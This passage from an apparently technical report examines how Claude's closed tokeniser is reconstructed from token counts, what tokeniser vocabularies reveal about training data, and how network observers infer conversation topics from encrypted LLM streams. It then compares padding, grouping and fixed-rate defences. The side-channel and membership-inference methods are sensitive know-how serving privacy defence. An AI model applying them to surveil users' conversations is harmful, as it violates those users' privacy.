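Land's *ctok* (2026), a free program with a similar name and the same purpose, comes much closer to Anthropic's own counts. It first adds marks for the start and end of each word and for capital letters, then looks for the split of the marked text that uses the fewest tokens.

With a raised dot for either word mark, "hello, world" becomes ·hello·,··world·. For models up to Opus 4.6, *ctok* splits it into three tokens:

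·hello· | ,· | ·world·

For newer models, which have a different vocabulary, it needs four:

·h | ello· | ,· | ·world·

The frame changes between models too, so the total for the same greeting goes up and then down again.

| Models | Confirmed entries | Tokens in "hello, world" | Frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 | 48,813 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Opus 4.7 | 15,283 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
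| Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 | 15,283 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

An auditor who compared only the totals in the first and last rows would wrongly conclude that the tokeniser hadn't changed. The much shorter list for the newer models is consistent with Anthropic having dropped many long English entries with Opus 4.7.

The space before "world" has no symbol of its own in the marked text because an end mark followed by a start mark implies it. "the" and " the" therefore don't need separate entries under this scheme. Half the entries in ctoc's list begin with a space, so many of them are probably duplicates. The marks for capitals may also explain why ctoc does badly on words such as STRATEGY. Anthropic's service counts two tokens for that word, which would fit one mark for capitals and one entry for the ordinary word, while ctoc falls back to single letters.

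Land supports each entry in the two lists with a recorded measurement, except for the marks themselves. For example, the message "the" takes 12 tokens on Opus 4.7, 11 of which are the frame. *New Claude tokenizer notes* (2026) separately records a count that agrees with that frame. On the new tokeniser, a string of 80,000 x's takes 80,011 tokens, which is one per letter plus 11. The older tokeniser grouped the x's in fours.

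Land compared *ctok* with recorded responses from Anthropic's service. It matched 962,053 of 962,054 texts in 350 languages for the older vocabulary and all of them for the newer one, but Land had used those texts to choose the entries. The held-out material was all code, and *ctok* matched all 250 programming documents and all 22 files in a set of programming languages. The results for ordinary languages therefore show how well the list fits texts Land had already seen, although it would be hard to fit nearly a million texts by accident with entries that had each passed their own test.

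*ctok* also never gave too low a count for any of the more than two million stored texts for each vocabulary. That is surprising if Claude's tokeniser replays merges in the usual way, because this sometimes produces more tokens than necessary. For example, a tokeniser that learned to merge "bc" first, then "ab" and "cd", would split "abcd" into "a", "bc" and "d", although "ab" and "cd" would be enough. A program that always finds the shortest split should then sometimes give a lower count than the official one. Either such cases are very rare with Claude's vocabulary or Anthropic's encoder looks for short splits.

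A provider can also change details unrelated to the vocabulary. Opus 5.5 counts two more tokens than Opus 5 for the same message, and version 1.4.0 of *ctok*, released in November 2026, doesn't yet account for this.

### Why equal counts leave the boundaries open

Even a program that always gave the right count could put the boundaries in the wrong places. Suppose a vocabulary has entries for "hell" and "hello" at the start of a word and for "oo" and "ooo" at the end. The tokeniser could split "hellooo" into hell + ooo or hello + oo. The service would report two tokens either way, but the token lengths would differ. *ctok* breaks such ties by taking the longest first token, so it would print hello + oo. Land's documentation presents this as one valid split and doesn't claim that Anthropic's tokeniser makes the same one.

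The ctoc report proposes a test for boundaries that uses only counts. It treats a position as a boundary if the counts for the two halves add up to the count for the whole string. The string "hellooo" has two tokens, and cutting it after either "hell" or "hello" gives 1 + 1 = 2. Both positions can't be boundaries, because the string would then have three tokens, so a matching sum doesn't confirm a boundary. In ordinary BPE, a sum that doesn't match does rule one out, because some token must span the cut. Inside a word, even this is unreliable for Claude, because each half is treated as a complete word with its own word marks when sent alone.

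A customer could settle the question by asking the model to repeat "hellooo", limiting the reply to one token, and seeing whether "hell" or "hello" comes back. The ambiguity doesn't matter for checking a bill, but it does for an operator who wants to simulate the token lengths that a network observer would see. That operator should record a real stream instead of relying on reconstructed boundaries.

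### What the order of merges reveals about training data

BPE merges the most frequent pair first, so the order of the merges depends on the text that the developer trained the tokeniser on. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a merge list to estimate the proportions of English, code and other languages in that text.

They collected sample text for each category and counted its pairs after every merge. If $\alpha_i$ is the share of category $i$ and $c_{i,p}$ is how often the pair $p$ occurs in its sample, the pair $m$ that the tokeniser merged next must satisfy

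$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,m} \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i\, c_{i,p} \quad\text{for every other pair } p$$

Here is a small example with invented counts per million bytes.

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| semicolon, line break | 0 | 20,000 |
| t, h | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| i, n | 28,000 | 8,000 |
| opening bracket, closing bracket | 0 | 15,000 |

Let $\alpha$ be the share of code. If the tokeniser merged the semicolon and line break before "th", then 20,000α ≥ 30,000(1 − α) + 5,000α, so at least two thirds of the training text was code. If it merged "in" before the brackets, then 28,000(1 − α) + 8,000α ≥ 15,000α, so at most 80% was code. A real list gives thousands of such limits, which together restrict the proportions to a narrow range. Some of them conflict because the samples are not the original training text, so the program finds the proportions that violate the limits by the smallest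 total amount. In GPT-4o's list, the semicolon and line break were the 52nd merge, which suggests that the training text contained a lot of code.

Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenisers they trained on known mixtures, 100 for each setting. They also tried two simpler methods, which need less access to the tokeniser. The table shows their results for mixtures of ten languages, converted into typical errors in percentage points.

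| What the observer has | Method | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random guess | 12 |
| Token counts for sample texts | Compare how compactly the tokeniser encodes each language | 7 |
| The vocabulary without its order | Assign each entry to the language that uses it most | 5 |
| The full merge list | Solve for the proportions | 0.015 |

English sources were harder to tell apart. For mixtures of five sources, such as books, web pages and Wikipedia, the error with the full merge list was about 1.3 points. The method also depends on samples that resemble the training text. When the researchers trained the tokenisers on web text but counted the pairs in Wikipedia articles, the error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points.

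Their estimates for commercial tokenisers include the following:

- 99% English for GPT-2
- 63% code and 3% text in languages other than English for GPT-3.5, whose tokeniser GPT-4 reused
- 39% text in languages other than English for GPT-4o
- 58% code, 39% English and 4% other languages for the first two generations of Claude

The change from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o matches the steep fall in the number of tokens needed for Hindi text, described in the first section. The Llama estimate is harder to explain, because Meta reported that 4.5% of the model's training data came from books, but the method estimates 23% for the tokeniser's training data. Hayase and colleagues suggest that Meta trained the tokeniser on a different mixture from the model. If so, a tokeniser is only indirect evidence about a model's training data.

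Anthropic closed its tokeniser with Claude 3, and neither ctoc nor *ctok* recovers a merge order, so outsiders studying current Claude models are limited to the two middle rows of the table. If the vocabulary method used ctoc's list, its estimate would also be biased towards OpenAI's training data, because most of that list came from candidates in GPT-4's vocabulary.

### Testing whether a particular source was in the data

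A publisher is more likely to ask whether a developer used the publisher's site. Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, gathered about 1.7 million pages from 4,133 websites and trained tokenisers on a random half of the sites. They then tried to work out from each tokeniser's vocabulary which sites were in that half.

The best method tested uses *shadow tokenisers*, which the tester trains on similar data, some with the site and some without it. Some vocabulary entries appear mainly in the tokenisers trained with the site. The more of these entries the target's vocabulary contains, the likelier it is that the developer used the site. With 96 shadow tokenisers and a target vocabulary of 200,000 entries, the method ranked a site that was in the data above one that wasn't 77% of the time (guessing would score 50%). With a vocabulary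 of 80,000, it did so 69% of the time. Comparing merge orders instead did no better than guessing.

Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, explain why rare vocabulary entries help show whether a developer used a site. A string enters the vocabulary if it occurs often enough in the training text, say 1,000 times. A string that occurs 50,000 times elsewhere gets in whether or not the developer used the site, so its presence is not evidence either way. But a string that occurs 900 times elsewhere and 200 times on the site gets in only if the developer used the site. Jain and colleagues therefore measured how much of a site's text falls on entries that are rare among the shadow tokenisers. Their method ranked the pairs correctly 87.5% of the time for the largest vocabulary, with at most 20 shadow tokenisers.

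These findings would be less conclusive for a single site. When Jain and colleagues set their test to wrongly flag 1% of the sites not used in training, it correctly flagged 37% of those that were. Half the sites in their benchmark were used, so a flag was right about 97% of the time. If a developer had used only one in 100 of the sites tested, a flag would be right about 27% of the time. The method worked better on large sites than on small ones. The tester also needs to know the training procedure and have similar data. No one has checked the method on a commercial tokeniser whose training data is known.

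Developers can try to remove the signal before they publish a tokeniser. Tong and colleagues dropped entries that occurred too rarely in the training text, but this made the tokeniser less efficient and only partly worked. Jain and colleagues adapted their test to each defence. When they deleted the entries that most clearly pointed to particular sites, the score of their original method fell to 55%, but a revised method reached 69% because words that had been single tokens now broke into fragments that revealed the site. Shuffling the merge order left the score at about 71%. Dropping rare entries lowered it to 59%, but only after about 115,000 of 200,000 entries were gone.

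A closed tokeniser makes this kind of test harder but does not prevent it. A publisher could send its own strings to the counting service and see which ones count as single tokens. The strings would need to be distinctive, such as a site's internal labels or user names, because a common phrase would prove nothing. Tong and colleagues point to an entry in OpenAI's vocabularies that comes from a single Reddit user's data. Without shadow tokenisers made by the same procedure, though, the publisher couldn't tell how surprising a single-token result was.

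### Whether to publish the tokeniser

OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek publish their tokenisers, and Tong and colleagues note that one purpose is transparent billing. A customer with the tokeniser can recompute the count for visible text, predict whether a document will fit into a request, and detect added instructions. Outsiders can also use it to see which languages a developer has neglected before they spend money on a service that charges by the token.

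The strongest reason to keep a tokeniser secret is that its merge list reveals the composition of the training data in detail. Rare entries may help someone prove that a developer used a particular site. Tong and colleagues mention Reddit's June 2025 lawsuit against Anthropic over the alleged use of Reddit users' data, so this is a real commercial risk. Secrecy can also protect other people, since a user name in the vocabulary shows that it appeared often in the training text.

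Keeping the tokeniser secret does little for customers' privacy, because the network attacks described earlier need only an ordinary account and a view of the traffic. It also does not hide the identity of an anonymous model, because the constant-difference test works with reported counts alone. And *ctok* already provides most of what a competitor or attacker would want for estimating lengths.

Keeping the tokeniser unpublished makes token counts harder to check. Land fitted *ctok* to the counts that Anthropic's service returned, so if that service overstated every count by the same rule, *ctok* would reproduce the overstatement. Outside observers can therefore use it to detect a reseller that inflates Anthropic's figures, or a bill that disagrees with Anthropic's own counter, but not to confirm that the counter is right. With a published tokeniser, they could check the counter on visible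 text, provided Anthropic really used that tokeniser.

A developer could publish its tokeniser without revealing the model's training data by training the tokeniser on a documented public collection instead. The vocabulary might then suit the model's data less well, and Hayase and colleagues warn that such mismatches can cause inefficient encoding and "glitch tokens", entries that the model hardly ever saw in training and that can make it behave strangely. The developer could also publish the list of entries without the merge order, which would hide most of the detail about the training mixture but not the rare entries. Customers could then check that a claimed split uses only real entries, but they couldn't always tell which of two equally short splits the service used.

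If a provider counts tokens for free, outsiders can recover most of its vocabulary, so keeping the tokeniser secret mainly protects the merge order and the rarest entries. That secrecy may help a company facing a copyright claim, but it doesn't benefit buyers, who can reasonably ask for the tokeniser, or at least a local counter, when negotiating a large contract.

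## Choosing a defence and checking that it works

An operator who wants to protect conversations from network observers has to change how the service sends its replies, even if its tokeniser is private. The table compares the main options for a stream like Cloudflare's, with 91 bytes around each token, and a model that writes a four-character token every 30 milliseconds.

| Defence | What a network observer can still measure | Data sent | Added delay |
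|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of 0 to 32 bytes | Number and timing of messages, approximate length of the reply | About 25% more | None |
| Padding to a fixed size | Number and timing of messages | About 15% more if the text is padded to 12 bytes, 12 times as much if padded to 1,024 | None |
| Grouping five tokens | Combined length and timing of each group | About 75% less | Up to 0.12 seconds |
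| Dummy messages | Blurred sizes and timing | Two to three times as much | None |
| Fixed sizes at a fixed rate | When the stream starts and ends | Depends on the rate | Up to one interval |
| Reply sent whole | Total length and total time | About 95% less | 12 seconds for 400 tokens |

A provider can use any of these defences. A gateway or an application developer can too, but only on the connection its own server controls. TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption standard, lets a server pad encrypted records, which may help developers whose web framework can't pad messages. Customers can usually only turn off streaming or choose a provider that pads.

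None of these defences hides the length of the customer's request, which on its own revealed the prompt's category about half the time in the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues. The customer's software can hide this length without the provider's help by adding spaces between the JSON elements until each request reaches one of a few set sizes. JSON allows any number of spaces there, and the server discards them before the model sees the prompt.

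### Random padding

Cloudflare adds a field called "p" to every event and fills it with text of random length. One event in its published example reads

`data: {"response":" southern","p":"ab"}`

The nine-character token " southern" gets two characters of padding and the two-character token " a" gets 29, so " southern" produces the smallest of the seven events in the example. Customers didn't have to change their programs when the field appeared.

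The padding in the example is the alphabet in order. That makes no difference under encryption alone, but if a service also compressed its stream, such predictable text would shrink to almost nothing, so random characters are safer.

Suppose a server adds between 0 and 32 bytes to each token, with every amount equally likely. The standard deviation of the padding is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{33^2 - 1}{12}} \approx 9.5 \text{ bytes}$$

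This padding hides the length of a single token well. If no token is longer than 12 characters, any combined length of text and padding from 12 to 33 is equally likely for every token length. Two thirds of events fall in that range, and an observer learns nothing about the token's length from them.

The total is much harder to hide because the random amounts partly cancel out. A reply of 400 tokens has about 1,600 characters and an average of 6,400 bytes of padding. The observer subtracts the 6,400 and is left with an error of

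$$\sigma\sqrt{400} \approx 190 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 12% of the text. The padding doesn't hide the number of packets at all, so the observer also knows that the reply has 400 tokens if each token has its own packet. The average token length is then 4 characters, give or take half a character. That is precise enough to distinguish a language that averages four bytes per token from one that averages two.

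Raising the error to half the text's length would take padding of 0 to 138 bytes per token. Random padding is also less effective for repeated text. If a chatbot gives exactly the same answer 100 times, an observer who recognises the repetition can average the recordings and estimate each token's length to within about one byte.

Wei and colleagues tested random padding on their medical chatbot with 50 fixed questions. With up to 48 bytes of padding per packet, accuracy in identifying the question fell nearly to the 2% expected from guessing for two of their speculative decoding methods. For REST, which drafts tokens from stored conversations, it fell from 100% to 27%. The padding increased the data by five to eight times, counting only the text of the tokens. With a 91-byte wrapper around each packet's text, the same padding would increase the data by roughly a quarter.

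### Padding to a fixed size

If every message has the same size, averaging no longer helps the observer, but the size is hard to choose. Wei and colleagues chose 1,024 bytes because some recent systems can produce up to 128 tokens in one step. Their packets held about 4.5 bytes of text on average, so padding expanded the text 230-fold. Counting each packet's 91-byte wrapper, the total data would grow about 12-fold. A smaller size would work if the server held back any text that didn't fit and sent it in the next message.

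OpenAI pads to a much smaller size. Its padding field is named "obfuscation", and Microsoft describes the contents as random text of variable length. *complex_object_streaming.yaml*, a recorded exchange with OpenAI's API in a public code repository, contains a GPT-5 response from November 2025 that gives some facts about *The Lord of the Rings* in 43 text events. In every event, the text and filler add up to 12 characters, counting the backslashes that JSON puts before quotation marks. For example, the event for " Tolkien" has eight characters of text and four of filler, and the event for "J" has one and eleven.

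The filler's content is therefore random but its length is not, and all 43 events are the same size, which fits OpenAI's description of the field. The filler and its label add about 25 bytes to an event of roughly 270 bytes.

One recording can't show how the service treats a token longer than 12 characters. It also can't show whether the filler is measured in characters or bytes, because all the text is plain English. If it is measured in characters, a Russian or Japanese token would still produce a larger event. An auditor should test both long tokens and non-English text.

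An observer of this stream could still count its 43 events, which would give a fair estimate of the 55 visible output tokens reported in the usage field. The exchange also took 14.4 seconds, far longer than 55 tokens normally need, because the model first wrote 640 hidden reasoning tokens. Padding the text events doesn't hide that wait.

The number and timing of messages are especially revealing for agents. Pouryousef and colleagues retrained their classifier without any measurements of packet size or data volume. Its accuracy at identifying which of ten tasks a team of agents was doing fell from about 86% to 54% or 59%, depending on how the agents were organised. Even perfect size padding would probably leave a signal of that strength.

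### Grouping tokens

A server that sends several tokens in one event hides their individual lengths. It also saves data, because the tokens share a wrapper. The observer still learns each group's combined length and often the number of tokens in it, as Zhang and colleagues found with NetEcho.

Sending tokens in fixed-size groups or at fixed intervals does not remove the signal from speculative decoding. If the server sends an event after every fifth token, an observer can estimate generation speed from the gaps between events. If it sends whatever is ready every 150 milliseconds, the observer can estimate the speed from the size of each event. In both cases, fast stretches can indicate predictable text.

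Wei and colleagues combined the output of up to 20 steps. When the questions were rephrased versions of those in the training data, the attack's accuracy fell from 40% to 18% for REST, from 20% to 4% for BiLD and from 14% to 5% for LADE. At 30 milliseconds per step, a user would see new text only every 0.6 seconds if 20 steps were combined. This may be acceptable for a long report but would make a chat feel slow.

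McDonald and Bar Or think that Google, Anthropic and Alibaba probably group tokens to reduce the number of network messages or screen updates, not for security. If so, any of them could change its grouping to make replies feel faster without considering the effect on privacy.

### Dummy messages

A server can also insert messages that carry no text. The customer's program discards them, but a network observer can't easily tell them from real messages if their sizes and timing are similar.

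McDonald and Bar Or simulated adding dummy messages to recorded traffic. They inserted about two dummies for every typical gap between real messages and drew their sizes from a distribution based on the real sizes. Traffic grew to two or three times its original volume. They prefer this method to sending at a fixed rate because each real token still leaves as soon as the model has written it.

Dummy messages obscure totals less than they obscure individual messages. If the server inserts them at a steady average rate, an observer can estimate their number from the reply's duration and subtract it, much as with random padding.

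### Fixed-rate sending and whole replies

The most thorough defence for a stream is to send messages of one size at regular intervals, even when there is no new text. Such defences have a reputation for high overhead, largely because researchers developed them for web browsing. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, BuFLO, an early fixed-rate defence, needed over 100% extra bandwidth. Tamaraw, a later one, needed 135% and made pages 78% slower on the Tor network.

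Chat text takes much less data than web pages. Suppose a server sends one 256-byte packet every quarter of a second. That is about 1 kilobyte per second, compared with 3.2 for an unprotected stream that sends each token in its own 95-byte packet. The protected stream uses less data because several tokens share each packet's 91 bytes of overhead. The remaining 165 bytes hold about five times as much text as the model writes in that interval. If a burst doesn't fit, the server sends the rest in the next packet. The user waits at most an extra quarter of a second for each piece of text, unless there is a backlog.

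The observer would still see how long the stream lasts. The server can hide most of this by starting the packets as soon as the request arrives and continuing them until the stream reaches one of a few set durations, such as 15, 30, 60 or 120 seconds. The user can read the finished answer while the empty packets continue. With four possible durations, the observer learns at most two bits per reply. This design suits text but not agents that send images and files, because they send data in bursts too large for any modest rate.

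Operators with more varied traffic could consider NetShaper, which McDonald and Bar Or describe as a separate device on the network path. It adjusts the size and timing of traffic at regular intervals and puts a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn. Operators can tighten the limit, but this uses more bandwidth and adds delay.

Sending the whole reply at once is simpler, and customers can often choose it themselves, but an observer can still see its total length and how long it took. The delay doesn't matter for jobs that run unattended, such as classifying documents overnight. The operator can also pad the finished reply to one of a few sizes and hold it until a set time. That would protect the translation and classification services whose reply lengths revealed the language or the answer.

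### Whisper Leak's scores before and after each defence

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences with the classifiers from their survey. The score is again the area under the precision-recall curve. They tested random padding live on Microsoft's Azure service, with and without the padding, and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic.

| Defence | Model | Measurements used | Before | After |
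|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o mini (Azure) | Both | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Groups of five tokens | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | Both | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Dummy messages | GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | Both | 98.1% | 93.3% |
| Dummy messages | Grok 3 mini | Sizes | 90.0% | 72.1% |
| Dummy messages | DeepSeek R1 (Azure) | Sizes | 87.8% | 70.8% |
| Dummy messages | Mistral Large | Sizes | 95.3% | 88.6% |
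| Dummy messages | Claude 3 Haiku | Sizes | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Dummy messages | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Sizes | 81.0% | 81.7% |

GPT-4o mini is close to a worst case. McDonald and Bar Or chose it for their summary because it was highly vulnerable and resisted the defences. For most of the other models they tested, groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk, and they couldn't explain why GPT-4o mini was different. Grouping also looks more effective in the simulation than in real services, since Alibaba's own grouping hardly protected Qwen2.5 in the survey.

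Dummies gave little protection to Claude and Gemini, which already grouped their tokens. Dummies lowered the scores based only on timing by at most eight points.

In the main survey, the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on GPT-4o mini on Azure with no defence, slightly below its score with random padding in the padding test. The undefended scores in the survey and the padding test differ by more than the effect of the padding, perhaps partly because of how the researchers balanced the two kinds of conversation. A before-and-after comparison is therefore meaningful only if the assessor collects and processes both sets of traffic in the same way.

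Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical. The survey offers some support for this when the topic is rare. The best classifier scored 93.4% on undefended GPT-4o mini on Azure, close to the score with padding. But if one conversation in 10,000 were on the target topic, its projected precision would be only 1.5% at 20% recall, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 1.3 in 1,000. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, precision would rise to about 60% if one conversation in 100 were on the topic, a risk few customers would accept.

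### Which providers have acted

OpenAI still offers padding, and its *Create chat completion* reference, which uses GPT-6.2 Astra in its examples, lists the setting that controls it. According to Microsoft, Azure copied OpenAI's field and Mistral added a parameter called "p" with a similar effect. xAI also reported a fix, but neither Microsoft nor the Whisper Leak paper explains how it works.

McDonald and Bar Or don't name the providers that declined to act or never replied. As of November 2025, their list of fixes omits seven of the 11 providers whose models they tested: Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. This doesn't show that any of the seven refused, since some may have changed their streams without announcing it. The NetEcho survey found padding on the chat pages of Anthropic and Google. Buyers should ask the provider about the specific API or chat page they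 plan to use, and measure its traffic.

### Whether some leakage is unavoidable

*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* gives a proof that efficient systems always leak something. The proof assumes that, before encryption, the average of some measurement, such as bytes sent in ten seconds, differs by $\Delta$ between two kinds of activity. Padding, delays and the network then distort the traffic by an average of at most $C$, and each unit of distortion changes the measurement by at most $L$.

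Each average can therefore move by at most $LC$. In the worst case for the observer, the two move towards each other, which leaves a difference of $\Delta - 2LC$. If the observer's equipment preserves at least a share $\rho$ of this difference and the two activities are equally likely, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of at least

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\rho\,(\Delta - 2LC)}{4}$$

In the paper's example, with $\rho = 0.8$, $\Delta = 1$ and $LC = 0.2$, the accuracy is at least 62%. If an observer is right 62% of the time on each reply and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 replies on the same subject would be right nearly 90% of the time.

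The proof applies only when $2LC$ is smaller than $\Delta$, meaning the defence is too weak to cover the difference. If $LC$ were 0.5 in the example, the formula would guarantee only 50%, the same as guessing. The paper assumes weak defences on the grounds that businesses won't accept the bandwidth and delay of strong ones. That is plausible for video or for web pages on Tor, but much less so for chat text, which a server can send at a fixed rate using about a kilobyte per second.

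The amount of distortion is also a poor measure of protection. Adding 1,000 bytes to every packet distorts the traffic heavily but leaves the size differences between packets unchanged. The paper lists estimating $C$ and $L$ from real traffic as an open problem, so an operator can't yet use the formula to certify a service.

The result is more useful as a warning about low-overhead defences. The paper notes that recent attacks still reach over 90% accuracy against WTF-PAD and FRONT, two such defences for web browsing. It recommends minimising leakage within limits, for example 10% more bandwidth and 50 milliseconds of extra delay. Operators should question these limits, because the quarter-second design above exceeds the one on delay but needs less bandwidth than an unprotected stream, and many users would hardly notice the wait.

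Under any of these defences, an observer can still see that a customer connected to the service and when, and in most designs roughly how long the exchange lasted. Hiding the connection requires a different tool, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which Microsoft suggests as an extra layer. A VPN hides the service's address from the local network, but the packets inside it largely keep their pattern of sizes and times.

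### Rounding or withholding token counts

Encryption already hides reported token counts from network observers, so withholding them from customers doesn't protect against the attacks above. A provider might still withhold them to conceal the length of its instructions or reasoning, or the tokeniser of an anonymous model.

Rounding token counts does little to hide them from a determined customer. Suppose a service rounds prompt counts to the nearest ten, so it reports a 27-token message as 30. The customer can add words known to take one token each until the report changes to 40. This happens after the eighth word, when the true count reaches 35, so the original message must have had 35 − 8 = 27 tokens. By choosing how many words to add each time, the customer can find the exact count in about four requests.

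Rounding makes routine checks harder. Several of the surpluses *AgentProv* found on OpenRouter were between one and seven tokens, and a customer who saw only rounded counts could miss them. If the service also bills by the rounded count, the bill is distorted most for short requests. The sample response in OpenAI's reference has 19 prompt tokens and 10 reply tokens, and rounding each up to the next hundred would turn 29 tokens into 200. If the service bills exactly and rounds only the reported counts, the errors largely cancel over a month, but the customer can't check any single request.

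Withholding the count of hidden reasoning tokens would hurt customers more than withholding any other count, because they don't have the text to count the tokens themselves. Providers should therefore give paying customers exact counts, but application developers seldom need to pass these on to their own users.

OpenAI includes token counts in a Chat Completions stream only if the customer asks for them. Customers who check their bills should turn this option on and list interrupted requests separately, because the counts for those requests may be missing.

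### An acceptance test

An operator should test a defence before relying on it, and a buyer can ask to see the results. In the simplest test, which needs no classifier, the tester sends varied prompts, records the encrypted messages that reach the user and counts the different sizes. With fixed-size padding there should be only one size, or a few that the operator can explain. The prompts should produce long words, several scripts, emoji, code, refusals and errors, since the padding may not cover all of these. The tester should also check the final event, which contains the token counts, because extra digits make it longer unless the server pads it.

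The main test uses a classifier, with the observer, the secret and the background traffic chosen as described earlier. The tester collects traffic with the defence on and off during the same period, then trains a separate classifier on each set. The classifier trained on undefended traffic should succeed. If it fails, it is too weak, and a poor result on the defended traffic doesn't show that the defence works.

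The second classifier must be trained on defended traffic because a real observer can open an account and collect it. As in the earlier topic test, the tester should try several kinds of classifier on separate sets of measurements, with the number of messages now included as a set of its own. If a classifier scores well on any set, the defence has not adequately hidden the information in those measurements.

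The operator should set the tolerated precision before seeing any results. Suppose the observer is an internet provider, one conversation in 1,000 concerns the sensitive subject, and the operator decides that no more than 5% of flagged conversations should be correct at 20% recall. The classifier's false-alarm rate must then be at least

$$f \ge \frac{0.20 \times 19}{1{,}000} = 0.0038$$

because there must be at least 19 false alarms for every correct flag. This means at least 38 false alarms in 10,000 background conversations. A result of exactly 38 would be too close to call. With 50, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is above the limit.

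The tester should repeat the calculation at lower recall, since an observer may be content to catch a few people with certainty. Whisper Leak projected a precision for Gemini 2.5 Pro of 1% at 20% recall but 100% at 5% recall, though the 100% figure comes from a small background sample. The tester should also combine several conversations by the same simulated user, because a defence that works for one reply may fail when an observer analyses 25 together.

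The operator needs to repeat the test after each of these changes:

- **A new model.** Its stock phrases and typical reply lengths may make some topics easier to recognise.
- **A new tokeniser.** Longer tokens may exceed the padded size, and the number of messages for the same text will change.
- **New serving software or settings.** An update may turn on speculative decoding, group tokens differently or drop the padding field.

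The check on message sizes takes little enough work to run every day, which would catch a missing padding field before the next full test. It should cover each connection separately, since a gateway or a customer's own setting can remove padding that the provider still sends. If the defence fails a test after an update, the operator can undo the update or send replies whole instead of streaming them until the defence passes again.
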